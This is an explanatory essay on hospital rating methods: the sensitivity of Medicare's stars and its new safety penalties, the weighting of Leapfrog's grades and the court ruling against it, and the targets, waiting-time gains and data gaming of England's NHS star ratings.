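Medicare publishes its methods and code, so outsiders can recalculate the ratings with different settings. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, did this for the 3,339 hospitals that received stars in 2021. They began with Medicare's method, which gave five stars to 11.1% of hospitals, four to 24.1%, three to 30.2%, two to 25.1% and one to 9.6%. Then they changed three parts of the method, one at a time, to alternatives that another designer might reasonably have chosen.

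The researchers first replaced Medicare's z-scores, which don't show whether a difference between hospitals matters to patients, with a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each measure. For example, the median time from arrival to departure in the emergency department averaged 151 minutes across hospitals, so a hospital at 151 minutes gets a z-score of zero. On the new scale, any time under 120 minutes gets 100 points, because a proper assessment takes a while and hospitals shouldn't be rewarded for rushing it. The score then falls smoothly to almost zero for times above 600 minutes, when most of the harm from waiting has already happened. A hospital at 151 minutes earns 99 points.

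Grouping the measures by factor analysis produced six groups instead of five. This avoids averaging unrelated measures, which was the old complaint about the Safety of Care group. Sixteen hospitals had too few results to get a score under the new grouping.

For the weights, they simply gave each of Medicare's five groups 0.20.

The table shows the effect of each change and the results of a simulation that varied all three. A centile is a hundredth of the ranking within a hospital's peer group.

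| Change to the method | Hospitals whose stars changed | Average change in rank | Hospitals that moved two or more stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 0–100 scale for each measure | 55.4% | 15.4 centiles | 9.9% |
| Groups from factor analysis | 31.9% | 6.6 centiles | Under 1% |
| Equal group weights | 24.5% | 2.6 centiles | Under 1% |
| All three varied together (average of 10,000 runs) | 51.8% | 15.0 centiles | About 9% |

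Standardisation had by far the largest effect, although the public argument over Medicare's stars had mostly been about weights. Barclay and colleagues use this result to question a proposal for personalised ratings, in which patients would set their own group weights on a website. The designers would still make the other influential choices.

The comparison somewhat understates the effect of weights, because moving from 0.22 to 0.20 is a much smaller change than replacing z-scores with fixed scales. Giving Mortality half of the total weight would presumably have changed many more hospitals' star ratings.

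### Why a quarter of ratings changed when ranks hardly did

Under equal weights, the typical hospital moved only 2.6 places in a ranking of 100, but almost one in four received a different star rating, partly because some hospitals were already close to a cut point.

A rough calculation shows how much this explains. If Medicare gave each rating to a fixed share of hospitals, such as five stars to the top 11%, an average move of 2.6 centiles would take about 2.6% of hospitals across any given cut point. With four cut points, about 10% of hospitals would change stars, compared with the 24.5% that actually did.

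Most of the rest probably comes from movement in the cut points. The results in Barclay and colleagues imply that roughly 800 hospitals rose and only about 20 fell, whereas rises and falls would have been about equal if hospitals had only traded places. The share with five stars grew from 11.1% to 13.8%, and the share with one star shrank from 9.6% to 6.6%. K-means clustering doesn't fix how many hospitals get each rating, and scores are packed closely in the middle of the scale, so a slight change in the distribution of scores can move a cut point past hundreds of hospitals.

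The two sets of weights agree closely on the order of hospitals, so the 24.5% doesn't mean that they disagree about which hospitals are better in a quarter of cases. A hospital that moved from two stars to three in this test would have had good reason to publicize the gain, but almost no evidence that it had overtaken any other hospital.

### Ten thousand versions of the rating

The simulation varied all three design choices at once. Each of its 10,000 runs used either z-scores or the fixed scales, and either Medicare's five groups or the six from factor analysis. Each run also drew its group weights at random from distributions centred on Medicare's, so most runs used weights fairly close to the official ones.

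On average, 51.8% of hospitals received a different star rating from their official one, with the middle half of the runs between 44.2% and 59.7%. Ratings were somewhat less stable for hospitals that reported only three groups, at 60.0%, but there were only 100 of them.

Under other reasonable methods, an average of 39.2% of five-star hospitals lost at least one star, though only 7.9% fell to three stars or below. Among hospitals that officially had four or five stars, 79.0% stayed in that range, compared with only 58.9% of hospitals that had one or two stars. A large minority of the hospitals that Medicare presented as below average would therefore have had at least three stars under another method. Some of this upward movement is again due to cut points, since the alternatives tended to produce more high ratings overall.

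Barclay and colleagues conclude that a gap between the top two and bottom two categories may reflect a real difference in care, but that nobody should assume this of neighbouring categories. Their evidence supports this, so the ratings can help a patient choose between a five-star and a two-star hospital but are of very little use for choosing between four and five stars.

The 51.8% depends on fixed scales whose thresholds the researchers set themselves, and someone who wants stars to show relative performance could reject those scales. But Medicare's z-scores are also a choice, and even the two milder changes moved a quarter and a third of hospitals. The simulation kept each hospital's results the same and changed only the calculation, so it did not include the additional uncertainty from chance when hospitals have few patients.

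The researchers found no public explanation of why Medicare preferred its specification to others. They contrast this with Baby-MONITOR, a US composite for neonatal intensive care. Its developers tried five ways of weighting and combining the measures and justified their choice by showing that all five gave similar results. Medicare could run the same test before each change of method. Even if the results differed, hospitals and patients would know which ratings depended on the choice of method.

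### Poor safety behind a good average

The formula has another property that better statistics can't remove. Because it adds up group scores, it allows full compensation. Suppose a hospital is 1.5 standard deviations above average on four groups and 1 standard deviation below average on Safety of Care. Its overall score is:

(0.78 × 1.5) − (0.22 × 1.0) = 0.95

A hospital that scores 0.9 on all five groups has an overall score of 0.90 and ranks below the hospital with below-average safety. If the cutoff for five stars were 0.92, only the hospital with below-average safety would receive five stars.

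Giving safety more weight would be of limited help. With a weight of *w* on safety, the hospital in the example scores 1.5 − 2.5*w*, so even at a weight of 0.40 it scores 0.5, well above average. That weight would also reduce the other four groups' combined share of the rating from 78% to 60% at every hospital, including those with no safety problem.

A cap avoids this. It limits the overall rating when one critical measure group is poor and leaves every other hospital's score alone.

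### Four stars at most, then one star off

Medicare held meetings for about three years on giving safety more emphasis before it formally proposed a change in July 2025. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025), a fact sheet on the final rule of 21 November 2025, confirms that Medicare adopted the change. Medicare said the aim was to stop hospitals with safety scores in the worst quarter nationally from receiving five stars.

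In the 2026 ratings, a hospital in the lowest quarter on Safety of Care can't receive more than four stars. From 2027, a one-star reduction replaces this cap and applies to every hospital in that quarter with more than one star. Both rules apply only to hospitals that report at least three safety measures.

| Stars from the overall score | 2026 rating if safety is in the lowest quarter | 2027 rating if safety is in the lowest quarter |
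|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reduction would have affected far more hospitals than the cap. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports Medicare's estimates, which used 2024 data on 2,847 hospitals. The cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 hospitals (0.5%), while the reduction would have lowered those of 459 (16%).

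The cap affects few hospitals because safety already makes up 22% of the score, so a hospital that does badly on safety rarely reaches five stars. The reduction also affects the much larger group of hospitals with two, three or four stars. It still affects fewer than a quarter of all hospitals, because one-star ratings cannot go any lower and hospitals with too few safety measures are exempt.

### Arguments over the safety rules

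Medicare's main argument is the medical principle of doing no harm. Patients may accept slow service or bad food, but they don't expect to catch an infection in the hospital. At the briefing, officials and contractors also said the stars should be consistent with other federal programmes that prioritise patient safety.

Hospitals asked whether the change would make the other measure groups count for less. CMS replied that a hospital in the lowest quarter on safety could still earn four stars through strong results elsewhere, and that the overall approach hadn't changed much. This is a good defence of the 2026 cap but a weaker one of the 2027 reduction, under which such a hospital needs five-star results overall to end up with four.

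The reduction also counts poor safety twice, because a bad safety score already lowers the overall score through its 22% weight before the hospital loses a further star. Medicare may want this, but it gives safety much more influence in one part of the scale than in the rest. A hospital that improves from average to excellent on safety gains only through the 22% weight, while one that slips just into the lowest quarter loses a whole star.

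This creates a new cut point, and because many safety events are rare, chance will decide on which side of it some hospitals fall.

Hospitals also asked why Medicare had used the lowest quarter instead of a fixed standard. A lowest quarter always exists, however safe hospitals become. CMS acknowledged that a hospital could improve overall and still receive a lower rating. It answered that hospitals still have room to improve, because no safety measure is close to "topped out", the point at which most hospitals do so well that Medicare retires the measure. It also wanted to put pressure on more hospitals than a handful of extreme cases.

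That argument is reasonable for now, but it weakens as care improves. A fixed standard, such as a maximum infection rate, would let every hospital avoid the penalty by becoming safe enough. It would also require Medicare to set the limit and justify it.

Neither rule stops good scores on some safety measures from offsetting a bad score on another. Suppose a hospital is 3 standard deviations worse than average on bloodstream infections and 0.5 better than average on each of the other seven measures. Its safety average is (−3 + 3.5) ÷ 8, or about 0.06. The hospital therefore scores close to average on safety and keeps all its stars, even though its bloodstream infection score is among the worst in the country.

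The exemption for hospitals with few safety measures leaves another gap. Hospitals that report four groups instead of five are most often missing Safety of Care, so many smaller hospitals fall outside the rule. If the hospital that scored 1.5 on four groups reported no safety measures, its overall score would be 1.5 instead of 0.95, and it would face no cap. Medicare can't penalise results it doesn't have, and having too few cases isn't evidence of bad care. But patients may well read five stars as a sign that a hospital is safe, even if its safety hasn't been measured.

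Medicare also doesn't show when it has applied the cap, either on its website or in the private reports it sends to hospitals. A hospital can find out by checking whether its overall score falls in the five-star range for its peer group. With some effort, researchers can identify the lowest quarter from the published data and code. To a patient, four stars could mean a hospital that is good at everything or one that is excellent at most things and poor at safety. Patients would learn more from a short warning beside the stars than from the loss of a star.

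### The 2026 ratings

Medicare presented the 2026 results to hospitals in January and planned to publish them on 13 May. It rated 3,203 hospitals, up from 2,891 the year before. The cap lowered 15 of them from five stars to four, almost exactly as Medicare had estimated.

New measures changed the ratings more than the cap did. Medicare added a hospital-wide death rate and five measures from a survey of outpatient surgery patients. The death rate alone gave 89 hospitals enough measures for a rating. It also moved 257 hospitals from the three-group category to the four-group category and 58 from four groups to five. In a separate test, the survey measures moved another 114 hospitals up a category. Hospitals that moved were compared with different hospitals and had different cut points, so their stars could change because of the move alone.

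Medicare also switched its calculations from the statistical program SAS to R, and it reports broadly consistent results from the two. This is reassuring because a default software setting caused problems in the first releases.

Of the hospitals with ratings in both years, about 53% kept the same stars, 29% rose and 18% fell. That is a lot of movement for a system with fixed weights. CMS says a hospital's stars may change because its own results changed, other hospitals improved or declined, it was close to a cut point, or it moved to another peer group. The totals don't show how many hospitals changed for each reason.

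Better care across the country is unlikely to explain why more ratings rose than fell, because z-scores reset the national average to zero every year and hospitals can't all improve relative to one another. New measures, shifts in cut points and the addition of 350 newly rated hospitals could each have raised the ratings of hospitals that already had them. Fixed weights have made it easier for a hospital to work out why its score changed, but they haven't made its stars stable from year to year.

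### The rules for 2027

It is not entirely clear whether Medicare considered further changes in 2026. CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), the fact sheet on a rule proposed in July, mentions a proposal to emphasise Safety of Care in the star ratings. But the mention appears only in the introduction and is nearly the same as a sentence in the November 2025 fact sheet, so it may have been left over from that version. Health Policy Alternatives' *Medicare Program* (2026), a 123-page summary of the proposed rule, has no section on star ratings.

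Medicare issued the final version on 3 November 2026. *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) covers payments to hospitals. The one-star reduction, which Medicare adopted in 2025, therefore appears to be on course for the 2027 ratings.

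## Leapfrog's letter grades and the disagreement between hospital raters

Private organisations also rate US hospitals, and their ratings often conflict with Medicare's stars. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded by large employers, gives most general hospitals a safety grade from A to F every spring and autumn. The grades rely partly on a voluntary survey that Leapfrog started in 2001. In March 2026, a federal judge ruled that Leapfrog's way of grading hospitals that skip the survey was unfair and deceptive.

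### From 22 measures to a letter

The Leapfrog Group's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) explains how Leapfrog calculated the spring 2026 grades. Each grade combines up to 22 measures in two groups, and each group counts for half. The ten outcome measures record harm to patients, such as falls, infections and objects left in the body after surgery. The twelve process and structural measures cover practices that should make care safer, such as ordering drugs by computer, scanning bar codes before giving medication, staffing intensive care with specialists, and communicating well with patients.

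Twelve of the 22 measures come from Leapfrog's survey and the rest from Medicare. Leapfrog turns each result into a z-score, multiplies it by the measure's weight, adds up the weighted scores and adds 3. A hospital that is average on everything therefore scores 3.0. Scores in spring 2026 ran from about 1.2 to 3.9, according to an explanation for hospitals from the Leapfrog Group (2026). Leapfrog kept the cut points from the previous autumn, whereas Medicare's clustering sets new ones for each release.

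Good scores on some measures can fully offset bad scores on others in Leapfrog's grade, as in Medicare's average. A hospital that is one standard deviation better than average on every practice and one standard deviation worse on every kind of harm also scores 3.0.

### The weighting formula

Leapfrog gives each measure points according to a formula:

Evidence + (Impact × Opportunity × Number of components)

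Evidence is 1 or 2, depending on how strong the research behind the measure is. Impact runs from 1 to 3 and reflects how many patients the problem affects and how badly it harms them. Opportunity is 1 plus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, up to a maximum of 3, so measures on which hospitals differ more get more weight. The number of components is ten for PSI-90, which is a composite, and one for every other measure. Leapfrog then scales the points so that each half of the grade adds up to 50%.

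| Measure | Evidence | Impact | Opportunity | Components | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 10 | 25.0 | 15.0% |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 2 | 3 | 1.88 | 1 | 7.6 | 4.6% |
| Air embolism | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.4% |
| Intensive-care staffing | 2 | 3 | 1.61 | 1 | 6.8 | 6.8% |
| Ordering drugs by computer | 2 | 3 | 1.38 | 1 | 6.1 | 6.1% |
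| Nurse communication | 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.0% |

As in Medicare's early stars, PSI-90 is the heaviest measure, but here hospitals can see its weight in advance. Nearly all of that weight comes from the multiplier of ten. If PSI-90 counted as one component, its weight would be 2.7%. It also takes up so much of the outcome half that bloodstream infections get a lower weight than intensive-care staffing, despite earning more points.

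One weakness of the opportunity score is how it treats rare events. Air embolisms (air bubbles in the bloodstream) are so rare that the standard deviation is about five times the mean. The measure therefore gets the maximum opportunity score, although much of the variation is probably chance.

The opportunity score also depends on whether a measure counts successes or failures. Hospitals average 83.55 out of 100 for ordering drugs by computer, with a standard deviation of 31.80. If Leapfrog recorded the points that hospitals lost instead, the average would be 16.45 and the standard deviation would be the same. The opportunity score would rise from 1.38 to 2.93, and the measure's weight from 6.1% to about 9.8%, even though nothing had changed at any hospital.

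Leapfrog sometimes has to change the weights because it depends on Medicare's data. Medicare paused its reporting of how quickly staff respond to patients, so Leapfrog dropped that measure for autumn 2026 (Leapfrog Group, *About the Grade*) and gave more weight to nurse communication. The Leapfrog Group's *2026 Hospital Safety Grade Methodology Changes* (2025) estimated that this weight would rise from 3.0% to 5.1%.

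### Hospitals that skip the survey

If a hospital has no result for a measure, Leapfrog usually moves that measure's weight to the others in the same half of the grade. It doesn't grade hospitals that lack PSI-90, more than six process and structural measures, or more than five outcome measures. Medicare's data can fill the gaps for infections, but a hospital that skips the survey still lacks seven process and structural measures, one more than the limit. Leapfrog had to assign scores for some of those seven measures to grade such a hospital.

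Leapfrog assigned scores to hospitals that didn't answer its survey on four measures: ordering drugs by computer, bar codes, intensive-care staffing and hand hygiene. The ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) describes how Leapfrog changed its rule for assigning them. Before autumn 2024, Leapfrog used the hospital's own recent score if it had one. Otherwise it gave the hospital the average of similar hospitals, except on intensive-care staffing, where a hospital with an intensive-care unit got the lowest category. Leapfrog came to think this gave non-participants credit they hadn't earned. A hospital with poor practices could score better by not answering the survey.

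From autumn 2024, Leapfrog put a hospital with no score from the previous two rounds in the lowest category on all four measures. These categories were worth 15, 25, 5 and 15 points, each out of 100, for a total of 60 out of 400. The average participating hospital had 362 in spring 2025, and none was in the lowest category on all four. Leapfrog left out the other three missing measures and moved their weight, which raised the combined weight of the four assigned scores from 24% of the grade to 31%.

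As a rough estimate from Leapfrog's spring 2026 figures, a hospital that skipped the survey and was exactly average on everything else would lose about 0.58 points under the 2024 rule and score 2.42. Under the earlier rule it would lose about 0.13, all of it for intensive-care staffing. The difference is large on a scale where the worst hospital in the country scores about 1.2 and the average hospital 3.0.

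### Leapfrog grades against Medicare stars

*Hospital Rating Organizations’ Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter grades and star ratings of 2,384 hospitals in 2023, treating an A as equivalent to five stars, a B to four, and so on. The two ratings differed for 70% of hospitals and were two or more categories apart for 25.1%. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means both raters put hospitals in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

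The 70% figure is less informative than it looks, because the two raters assign their top and bottom ratings at different rates. Leapfrog gave an A to 29% of hospitals and an F to only six hospitals. Medicare gave five stars to 14% and one star to 7%. The study's counts are enough to calculate what the figure would be if both raters ranked hospitals in the same order, or if their rankings were unrelated.

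| | Different category | Two or more categories apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters rank hospitals in the same order | 57% | 0.5% |
| Actual ratings | 70% | 25.1% |
| The two rankings are unrelated | 76% | 35% |

Even if the raters ranked hospitals in exactly the same order, more than half of the hospitals would fall in different categories. The 25.1% is stronger evidence of real disagreement, because differences in the share of hospitals assigned to each category explain almost none of it. It is closer to what unrelated rankings would produce than to what identical rankings would.

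Of the 688 hospitals with an A for safety from Leapfrog, 87 had one or two stars from Medicare, and 29 of the 159 hospitals with a D or an F had four or five stars. The raters agree more about hospitals at the extremes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Star ratings of Leapfrog’s 34 straight-‘A’ and ‘F’ hospitals* covered 11 hospitals that had earned an A in every release since 2012, and all ten of those with Medicare stars had four or five. Most of the 23 hospitals with an F had one or two stars, and none had more than three.

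An earlier study by Austin and colleagues (2015), in *Health Affairs*, also found little agreement among Leapfrog, *US News & World Report*, *Consumer Reports* and Healthgrades, a company that rates hospitals on deaths and complications. Only 10% of the 844 hospitals that at least one of the four rated as a high performer got that rating from another. Some disagreement is unavoidable when raters publish lists of different lengths, because a short list can't include every hospital on a longer one.

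### Why the raters disagree

Leapfrog and Medicare try to measure different things, so they can disagree about a hospital without either being wrong. Leapfrog rates only safety and bases half of its grade on hospitals' practices, while Medicare also counts readmissions and deaths from many causes. A hospital with few infections but many readmissions could deserve both an A and two stars. A fairer test, which Badr and colleagues didn't run, would compare Leapfrog's grade with Medicare's Safety of Care score.

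But raters also disagree when they claim to measure the same thing. Badr and colleagues compared how *US News* and Healthgrades scored hospitals on the survival of pneumonia patients 30 days after admission. The scores differed for 53.5% of hospitals, and by two or more categories for 40.8%. Scores for hip-fracture treatment differed for 61.2%.

Raters should find it even easier to agree on surgical objects left inside patients, because a hospital either had a case or didn't. Leapfrog recorded at least one case at 198 hospitals and Healthgrades at 444, but only 164 hospitals were on both lists. The researchers suggest that differences in methods, time periods and patients can explain such gaps. Both raters may have counted correctly, but a patient looking at both websites couldn't tell which was more relevant.

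Part of the disagreement probably also comes from arbitrary choices and chance. The recalculation of the 2021 stars showed that reasonable changes to Medicare's method alone can give about half of hospitals a different rating. Barclay and colleagues found that Leapfrog, unlike Medicare, had put all the important details of its method in one public document. But Leapfrog hadn't published a test of how other weights would change the grades or shown how uncertain each grade was.

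Bilimoria and colleagues (2019), in *NEJM Catalyst*, graded the hospital raters. They gave *US News* a B, Medicare's stars a C, Leapfrog a C-minus and Healthgrades a D-plus. These grades are also composite ratings, and they depend on which faults the graders considered most serious. Medicare's C applies to its old latent variable model.

### What the raters sell

Leapfrog, Healthgrades and *US News* all charge hospitals that want to use their ratings in advertising, according to Badr and colleagues. Healthgrades also sells consulting services to hospitals. Medicare charges no such fee, though the government has its own interest in the results because it pays for much of the care.

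Few hospitals will pay to advertise a C, so a rater that sells licences has a reason to give many hospitals good ratings. *US News* ranked 469 of the 2,384 hospitals regionally or nationally, but it called 1,702 of them (71%) "high performing" in at least one condition or procedure, which gave them something to advertise. This isn't proof of a commercial motive, because patients may find ratings for particular conditions more useful than an overall rank.

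Leapfrog also sells its data to insurers and others, under contracts that ranged from $7,500 to $252,607 in 2022. A hospital can't simply buy a better grade, because Leapfrog's formula doesn't include payments. But Leapfrog has a commercial reason to get more hospitals to complete its free survey, since their answers make the data more valuable. One internal document that the court quoted recommended raising participation to support Leapfrog's prices.

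### The Tenet lawsuit

Five hospitals in and around Palm Beach, Florida, owned by the hospital chain Tenet Healthcare, stopped answering Leapfrog's survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2024, three of them had a C and two had a D. After the rule changed that autumn, all five had a D or an F. The hospitals sued Leapfrog in April 2025 under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

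The hospitals argued that Leapfrog was punishing them for not supplying free data and presenting the punishment as a finding about safety. In 2021, when they last took part, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures for which Leapfrog now gave them 60. Their chief executives testified that they still followed the practices those measures covered. An internal analysis suggested that the hospitals could have received Cs without the assigned scores.

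Leapfrog replied that hospitals often decline to answer because they have something to hide. It compared them to a student who gets the right answer in an exam but doesn't show the working. The Leapfrog Group (2025) also argued that the hospitals were unsafe on other evidence, saying they were doing far worse than others at protecting patients from preventable errors. Most F hospitals also get low stars from Medicare, which doesn't use Leapfrog's survey. This lends some general support to Leapfrog's argument but is little evidence about these five.

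The expert witnesses disagreed about whether the four scores had changed the grades. Leapfrog's expert removed the scores and moved their weight to measures with real data, and the hospitals' grades stayed the same. The hospitals' expert gave the hospitals the average score on all seven missing measures and reached a different conclusion.

Both results could be correct. If Leapfrog's expert kept the weight within the same half of the grade, that half would have consisted entirely of five measures from patient questionnaires, so a hospital with dissatisfied patients would still have done badly. The other expert assumed the hospitals' practices were average, which nobody had checked since 2021. Judge Donald Middlebrooks found the evidence didn't settle the question, though he thought several facts, including the fall in grades after the change, supported the hospitals.

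The judge ruled for the hospitals on 6 March 2026, mainly because of what Leapfrog had told the public. Leapfrog said on its website that the grades reflected safety and not whether a hospital completed the survey. It also called the method peer-reviewed, which it wasn't. Leapfrog disclosed the assigned scores in a footnote, but a marketing professor who testified for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach it. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the method. Publishing a method in full, as Leapfrog did, is therefore not enough to tell patients what a grade means.

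Internal messages also damaged Leapfrog's case. Its chief executive, Leah Binder, had written that assigning the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". Patrick Romano, a member of its expert panel, called the plan a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation" and wrote that any penalty should be clear and unmistakable. The panel never voted on the change. Participation rose from 73% to 79% afterwards, but it had already risen from 64% in 2023, so the penalty may not explain the whole increase.

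The judge rejected the argument that hospitals that don't answer the survey have something to hide. Leapfrog hadn't tested whether non-participants performed worse, and Binder herself testified that the survey took two weeks of staff time. Leapfrog therefore lacked evidence for its assumption, but the assumption could still be true. A busy hospital may skip the survey to save time, and a hospital with bad results has another reason to skip it.

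The hospitals also presented evidence that patients had stayed away. At West Boca Medical Center, the number of people who came to the emergency department on their own fell by about 15% from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance arrivals fell by 3%. The comparison is useful because ambulance patients generally don't choose their hospital. But the figures came from the hospital's chief executive, and local competition or publicity about the lawsuit could also have affected the numbers. One patient with an open finger fracture left the same hospital against medical advice after his daughter looked up its grade.

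Middlebrooks barred Leapfrog from grading the five hospitals with its current method or a similar one, and ordered it to withdraw their last three grades. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals* reports that Leapfrog also had to tell customers who had paid for licences that a court had found the change deceptive and unfair. *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (Binder, 2026) called the decision a threat to patient safety and said the disputed rule was unlikely to have changed the hospitals' overall grades.

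### After the ruling

The order covered five hospitals, but Leapfrog applied the change nationally. In spring 2026 it gave no grade to 450 hospitals that had skipped its last two surveys. The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) lists them as "Grade Not Assigned". The same release reports that Florida rose from fifteenth to seventh among the states. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* links the drop in low grades to the removal of these hospitals. Florida's rise may have the same cause, since a state's results can improve when they no longer include its lowest-graded hospitals.

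The new rule more accurately reflects what Leapfrog knows, but hospitals that expect a bad grade can easily avoid one by not participating. Any rater that relies on voluntary answers has this problem, including those that survey AI companies. Leapfrog could instead grade non-participants on Medicare's data alone and print "declined to answer" beside the letter. Patients would then see both the grade and the refusal, although grades based on different measures would be harder to compare. According to Twenter, Leapfrog has since introduced "full transparency" badges to reward hospitals that complete every section of its surveys.

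WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026) reports that Middlebrooks turned down a further request from Leapfrog in June 2026. The actual appeal is before a higher court, the Eleventh Circuit, where the Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief on 10 September. Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reports that large news organisations are supporting Leapfrog because they think the case could restrict free speech and the press. If a rating is an opinion, courts have less room to scrutinise how a rater reaches it, but Leapfrog had presented its grades as the product of data and expert review.

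In November, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued Leapfrog and Binder. The suit concerns failing scores for hospitals that didn't take part in the survey (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*). The state repeats the charge that Leapfrog falsely described its method as peer-reviewed (Mayer, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog, says misleading hospital safety grades influenced patients' care*). It is also challenging Leapfrog's sale of accolades to hospitals (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*).

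## England's hospital star ratings, 2001 to 2005: targets, sanctions and gaming

England rated its hospitals mainly to manage them, rather than to help patients choose. From 2001 to 2005, each NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other health services, received between zero and three stars a year. The rating depended mostly on a few targets, especially for waiting times, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad one. Waiting times fell sharply under the scheme, but some trusts falsified their figures or neglected patients whom the targets didn't cover.

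### Stars with consequences

The first star ratings, in September 2001, covered only general hospital trusts, according to *Rating providers for quality* (2013) by the health think tank Nuffield Trust. A year later the government extended them to all trusts, including those that ran ambulances, mental health services and primary care.

Each rating summarised about 50 kinds of target, according to *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the main academic study of gaming under the scheme. A few were "key targets", such as the maximum wait for a planned operation. The rest formed a "balanced scorecard" of wider measures.

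Trusts with three stars could, in theory, get more money for buildings and equipment, more freedom over spending, and the right to apply for greater independence as a "foundation trust". A trust with no stars had to agree a recovery plan with officials. In the first ratings, 12 trusts got no stars. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hood describe the regime as "targets and terror" and compare it to the production targets of Soviet factories.

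The government handed the ratings to an inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, in 2002. The commission published the measures and formulas in advance, and its inspectors' findings could change a trust's stars. Its successor, the Healthcare Commission, left these inspections out of the final ratings. Trusts had complained that the inspections were burdensome and out of date, and unfair because not every trust had one in the year of the rating.

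### The fall in waiting times

The government cut its limit on waits for planned hospital treatment from 18 months in 2000 to 15 in 2002, 12 in 2003, nine in 2004 and six in 2005, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from Britain's Office of Health Economics.

Bevan and Hood report that at the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those countries also assessed their health services, but they neither published ratings to shame the worst performers nor tied results directly to rewards and penalties.

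Waiting times in England and Scotland could have differed before the stars began, so *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared changes over time in the two countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England. For example, if the share of patients with long waits fell by ten percentage points in England and rose by two in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of 12 points.

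They applied it to the shares of patients who had waited more than six, nine and 12 months. The results differed between published and unpublished data, but with both, the English regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) treats the different policies of England and Wales after 2001 as a similar natural experiment.

Difference-in-differences assumes that waits in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the English regime. The government was putting a lot of new money into the NHS at the time. If that money had reached English patients sooner than Scottish ones, the estimated effect of the targets would wrongly include the effect of the money.

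The comparison also can't separate the effect of the stars from that of the targets, dismissals and close supervision that came with them. Ambulance figures come closer, because the ambulance target predated the stars. From 1996, services had a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls (immediately life-threatening emergencies) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The same target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

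Emergency departments also improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, even though more people were coming. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that patients were more satisfied as a result.

### Four ways to meet a target

Most of these figures came from the trusts themselves. Bevan and Hood point out that when a trust reports that it has met a target, any of four things may have happened:

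- The trust is performing well on everything, including care that nobody measures.
- It has met the target by neglecting care that nobody measures.
- It has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, which they call "hitting the target and missing the point".
- It has missed the target and manipulated the data to hide this.

The star rating is the same in all four cases. Telling them apart requires data the rating doesn't use, such as the full spread of response times, patients' accounts or records of harm.

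### Ambulances and the eight-minute mark

Suppose an ambulance service answers 1,000 category A calls and reaches 720 of them within eight minutes and another 60 between eight and nine minutes. It scores 72% and misses the 75% target. If staff change the recorded times of 30 of those 60 calls to just under eight minutes, the service scores 75% and meets it. An official who sees only the percentage can't detect the change, but a graph of all the response times will show too many calls just inside the limit and too few just outside it.

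In 2003, the Commission for Health Improvement found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. If times are recorded honestly, the number of calls should fall unevenly as response times get longer, with no sudden jump at the target. Bevan and Hood show one pattern of "corrected" times, with a spike at eight minutes. Crews may have driven faster when they were about to miss the target, but they probably couldn't have timed their arrivals precisely enough to produce that spike.

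Ambulance services could also improve their figures without changing a recorded time. The rules were unclear about when timing started, and services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls as category A. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that had been classed as category A.

The target also set no limit on waits for the remaining 25% of calls. A service could reach 75% by concentrating on towns, where shorter distances make it easier to arrive within eight minutes. There were strong allegations that some services had moved ambulance depots out of rural areas for this reason.

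### Emergency departments during the measured period

Waiting times in emergency departments also bunched at their four-hour target, but much less sharply. This is weaker evidence of false recording. Staff can see that a patient has waited three and a half hours and hurry to treat or admit them, which the target was partly meant to encourage.

Doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association, their union, reported that hospitals also commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Patients who came in that period may really have had shorter waits, but the measured waits were a poor guide to the rest of the year. Bevan and Hood don't say what percentage of hospitals did this.

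Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for any emergency patient they admitted. At Surrey and Sussex Healthcare, inspectors found that staff had turned trolleys into "beds" by putting them in hallways.

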